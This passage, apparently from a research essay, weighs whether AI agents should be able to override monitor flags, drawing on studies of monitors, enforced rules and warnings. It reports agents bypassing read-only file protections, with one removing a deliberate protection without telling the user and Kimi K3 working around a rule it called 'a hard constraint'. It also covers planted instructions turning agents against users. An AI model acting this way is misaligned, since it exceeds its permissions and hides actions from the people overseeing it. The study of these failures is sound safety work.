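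The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. On two tasks examined more closely, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost entirely because agents built replacements for what they couldn't reach, for example by compiling tools from source. Because these limits were deliberate policies rather than mistakes, the figures show the burden of blocks in general, not how much of it agents could safely avoid by overriding them.

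*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested fixed rules that software enforced on agents in specific domains. Between 20% and 78% of task runs without this enforcement broke a rule that software could have enforced. Enforcement made those violations impossible, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without it. Narrow, exact rules like these probably produce few false positives, so an agent would gain little by overriding them.

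The last argument is that there aren't enough people to judge every dispute. Turan assumed that allowing one of the worst actions is 50 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. Under that assumption, the policy with the lowest total penalty on the 125 difficult actions was to ask about almost all of them, which would soon exhaust the reviewer. Agents also work at night and in parallel, so one person may be responsible for disputes from a dozen agents at once.

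### Reasons not to

The misjudgement that caused the flag may also cause the override. An agent that takes "clean up old branches" to include branches on the server will justify its override by writing that the user asked for the clean-up and that the branches are old. Both statements are true, but neither shows whether the user meant the server. Asking the agent to reconsider helps if it was careless, but much less if it misunderstood the request.

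An agent can also write a persuasive reason with almost no effort. People in a hurry often type gibberish when asked to explain an override, so a careful explanation from a person is some evidence that the objection is real. An agent will write a fluent paragraph whether or not it has a real objection. A reviewer therefore learns little from how convincing an agent's reasons sound, so a useful log would require facts that software can check.

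Training may make the problem worse. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and it finishes more of them by going ahead after a flag, training will tend to strengthen that habit. Even if every flag the agent ignored in training was false, the habit may carry over to correct ones. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites a related suspicion from Moonshot AI that training on long tasks explains why its model Kimi K3 sometimes does more than users asked, though this is a guess about one model rather than an experimental result.

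In Lim and Neo's own tests, agents often treated a refusal as a fault to fix. The tests continued 100 real coding sessions, with another AI model simulating the user and the computer. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. The three models tested got around the protection, or tried to, in 87% to 94% of sessions. One of them correctly recognized the protection as deliberate but removed it anyway without telling the user.

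An unexplained error is ambiguous because file permissions are often wrong by accident. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the sessions with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The clear rule removed most of the problem. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped doing either, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, Kimi K3 called the rule "a hard constraint" and then concluded that it needed to work around it. An agent that reasons like this would probably also find a reason to override a flag.

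### What makes overriding work among people

Letting people override works reasonably well on wikis and in hospitals because most of them act in good faith, they can face consequences later, others can often undo any harm they cause, and their judgement is fairly independent of the detector's. Agents only partly meet these conditions.

Agents mostly act in good faith, but that offers less protection than it does with Wikipedia editors. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excessive eagerness to help, an honest mistake about what the action affects, instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the agent's own. The company tuned its monitor for the first two because it has examples only of those. In both, the agent causes harm while trying to do what the user wants. Planted instructions are a different danger because they can turn a helpful agent against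 its user in the middle of a task, whereas a trusted Wikipedia editor rarely changes sides between edits.

Agents are harder to hold accountable than people. A forum member can lose an account and a doctor can lose a licence, but an agent has no comparable stake in what happens after the session, so the threat of a later penalty may not deter it. Developers can partly make up for this by withdrawing permission to override a particular rule after a bad decision, or by using reviewed overrides in training. A correction to a model reaches every copy, unlike a penalty for one person, but every copy may make the same mistake until then. Training on reviewers' decisions could also reward reasons that satisfy reviewers without justifying the override.

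Whether others can undo the harm depends more on the action than on who takes it. But an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone reads the log, and later work may depend on the first mistake. Designers can make some actions easier to undo. For example, the server could hide deleted branches for a week before removing them, which would make "log and proceed" much safer for the clean-up.

Independent judgement is the most doubtful condition. A Wikipedia editor's errors have little to do with those of a character-matching filter, but agents and monitors are often similar language models. Auto mode's monitor, for instance, was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, which checked the work of other Claude models. Such models may misread a vague request in the same way. When the monitor does notice a problem that the agent missed, an override discards that valuable disagreement.

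### How agents respond to warnings

Most experiments on agents and warnings concern "find another way". In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that checks each action before it runs. If the action looks unsafe, the agent receives the monitor's analysis, a risk rating and a suggestion to try something safer. The table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers have planted instructions.

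| Arrangement | GPT-4o: attacks that succeed | GPT-4o: user's tasks completed | Qwen2.5-14B: attacks that succeed | Qwen2.5-14B: user's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 56.2% | 26.9% | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Monitor stops the agent | 1.0% | 20.8% | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Monitor gives feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Giving the agent feedback prevented almost as many attacks as stopping it, and let it complete more of the user's tasks. The setup that stopped the agent also filtered its inputs, so the differences in results may not be due only to the choice between feedback and stopping. Both agents use models from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

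Fewer attacks succeeded when the monitor explained its warning. In another set of tasks with planted instructions, 86.5% of attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded without a monitor, 26.0% when the agent received only the risk rating, and 7.0% when it received the full analysis. This is a good reason to give agents an explanation, not only the name of a rule.

Feedback can't make up for a poor detector, though. Mou and colleagues also tried an existing monitor, ShieldAgent, in the same arrangement. Based on their accuracy figures for recorded AgentDojo actions, ShieldAgent flagged about 54% of safe actions, compared with about 7% for their own monitor. With ShieldAgent, the Qwen agent completed only 26.4% of the user's tasks, far fewer than with no monitor. The most likely reason is that when a harmless action was flagged, the agent often had no acceptable alternative, although the two monitors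 also explained their flags differently.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less favourable test of ToolSafe, using an agent based on Kimi 2.5. ToolSafe reduced the success rate of attacks through planted text from 60.2% to 2.9%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 57.7% to 10.1%. With the paper's own system, TRIAD, 7.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75.1% of the tasks. TRIAD's monitor can approve an action, tell the agent to refuse the whole request, or tell it to drop the harmful part and continue with the rest. Sun and colleagues were promoting a competing system and had changed the benchmark, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, an agent plausibly does better when the feedback identifies which part of the task remains legitimate.

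Disagreements between agents and monitors seem to end quickly after such feedback. When TRIAD asked for a revision, the monitor approved the next version or told the agent to refuse in 93.4% of cases. *RAIL Guard* (2026), which tested another system of this kind, found that no agent switched to a different unsafe action in 31 revisions. With so few revisions, the true rate of such switches could still be as high as about 9%.

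Warnings that leave the decision to the agent have worked less well. Before building TRIAD, Sun and colleagues tested existing guardrails on planted instructions and passed the guardrails' verdicts to the agent. Even when a guardrail detected the attack, fewer than 37.3% of attacks failed. These agents were already following an attacker's instructions, which is when permission to override is most dangerous.

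Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared advice with enforcement more directly. A second model predicted the consequences of the agent's actions. The agent could either consult this model and ignore its prediction, or a bad prediction blocked the action until the agent revised it. On office tasks, the average safety score across four models was 70.8 out of 100 with no predictions, 70.3 with optional advice and 77.5 with enforcement. The average task score fell from 86.8 with no predictions to 85.0 with advice and 83.2 with enforcement. On household tasks, enforcement helped some models and hurt others.

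The optional advice may have had so little effect because agents seldom asked for it. They consulted the predictor at least once in 25% to 47% of office tasks, and in at most 16% of household tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how agents would respond to a flag that always appears. When agents did ask, they usually changed their plans, but seldom to safer ones. In some recorded runs, an agent skipped its own checks because the predictor had predicted no risk, just as people do when a monitor gives no warning.

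Zhao and colleagues also inverted the predictions given to one agent under enforcement. Its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that hardly does anything breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that it understood the warnings.

Enforcement can help an agent finish its work. *EviACT* (2026), a system for repairing software, ran the same checks, such as whether the repaired program compiles, on 300 tasks both as advice and as requirements. The agent solved 72.7% of tasks with advice and 81.0% with enforcement. Over repeated runs, it solved 42 tasks only with enforcement and 11 only with advice. A program that doesn't compile is almost never a correct repair, so these flags were rarely wrong, whereas a flag on a branch deletion can be wrong.

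### A test of fallible warnings

No published experiment seems to compare agents told that a warning may be mistaken with agents given the same warning without that statement. Such a test would need warnings known to be right or wrong, and an agent that can actually override them.

Researchers could write pairs of tasks that lead to the same flagged action. In one task of each pair, the agent could discover a fact that makes the action acceptable, such as the user's list of branches to delete from the server. In the other, that fact would be missing or the agent could find one that makes the action unacceptable. The agent could always override the flag by recording a reason. A random third of the agents would see only the flag and its explanation, another third would also read that the flag may be wrong, and the rest would learn what share of flags are correct.

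The main results would be the override rates for correct and false flags (v and i in the formula above). Researchers should also record whether the agent looked for the relevant fact before overriding and whether its stated reason was true. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% in overrides of correct flags, they would need about 200 correct flags for each message, preferably from 200 different tasks. A longer version could show agents twenty false flags before a correct one, to test whether they develop something like the cry-wolf effect within a session.

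If the statement raised i from 40% to 80% and v from 2% to 3%, the ratio would rise from 20 to about 27, and designers should probably include it. If v rose to 20% instead, the ratio would fall to 4, which would be acceptable for an action that is easy to undo but not for deleting a colleague's work. Running the same tasks on a model before and after training that rewards finished tasks would also test the suspicion that such training teaches agents to discount flags.
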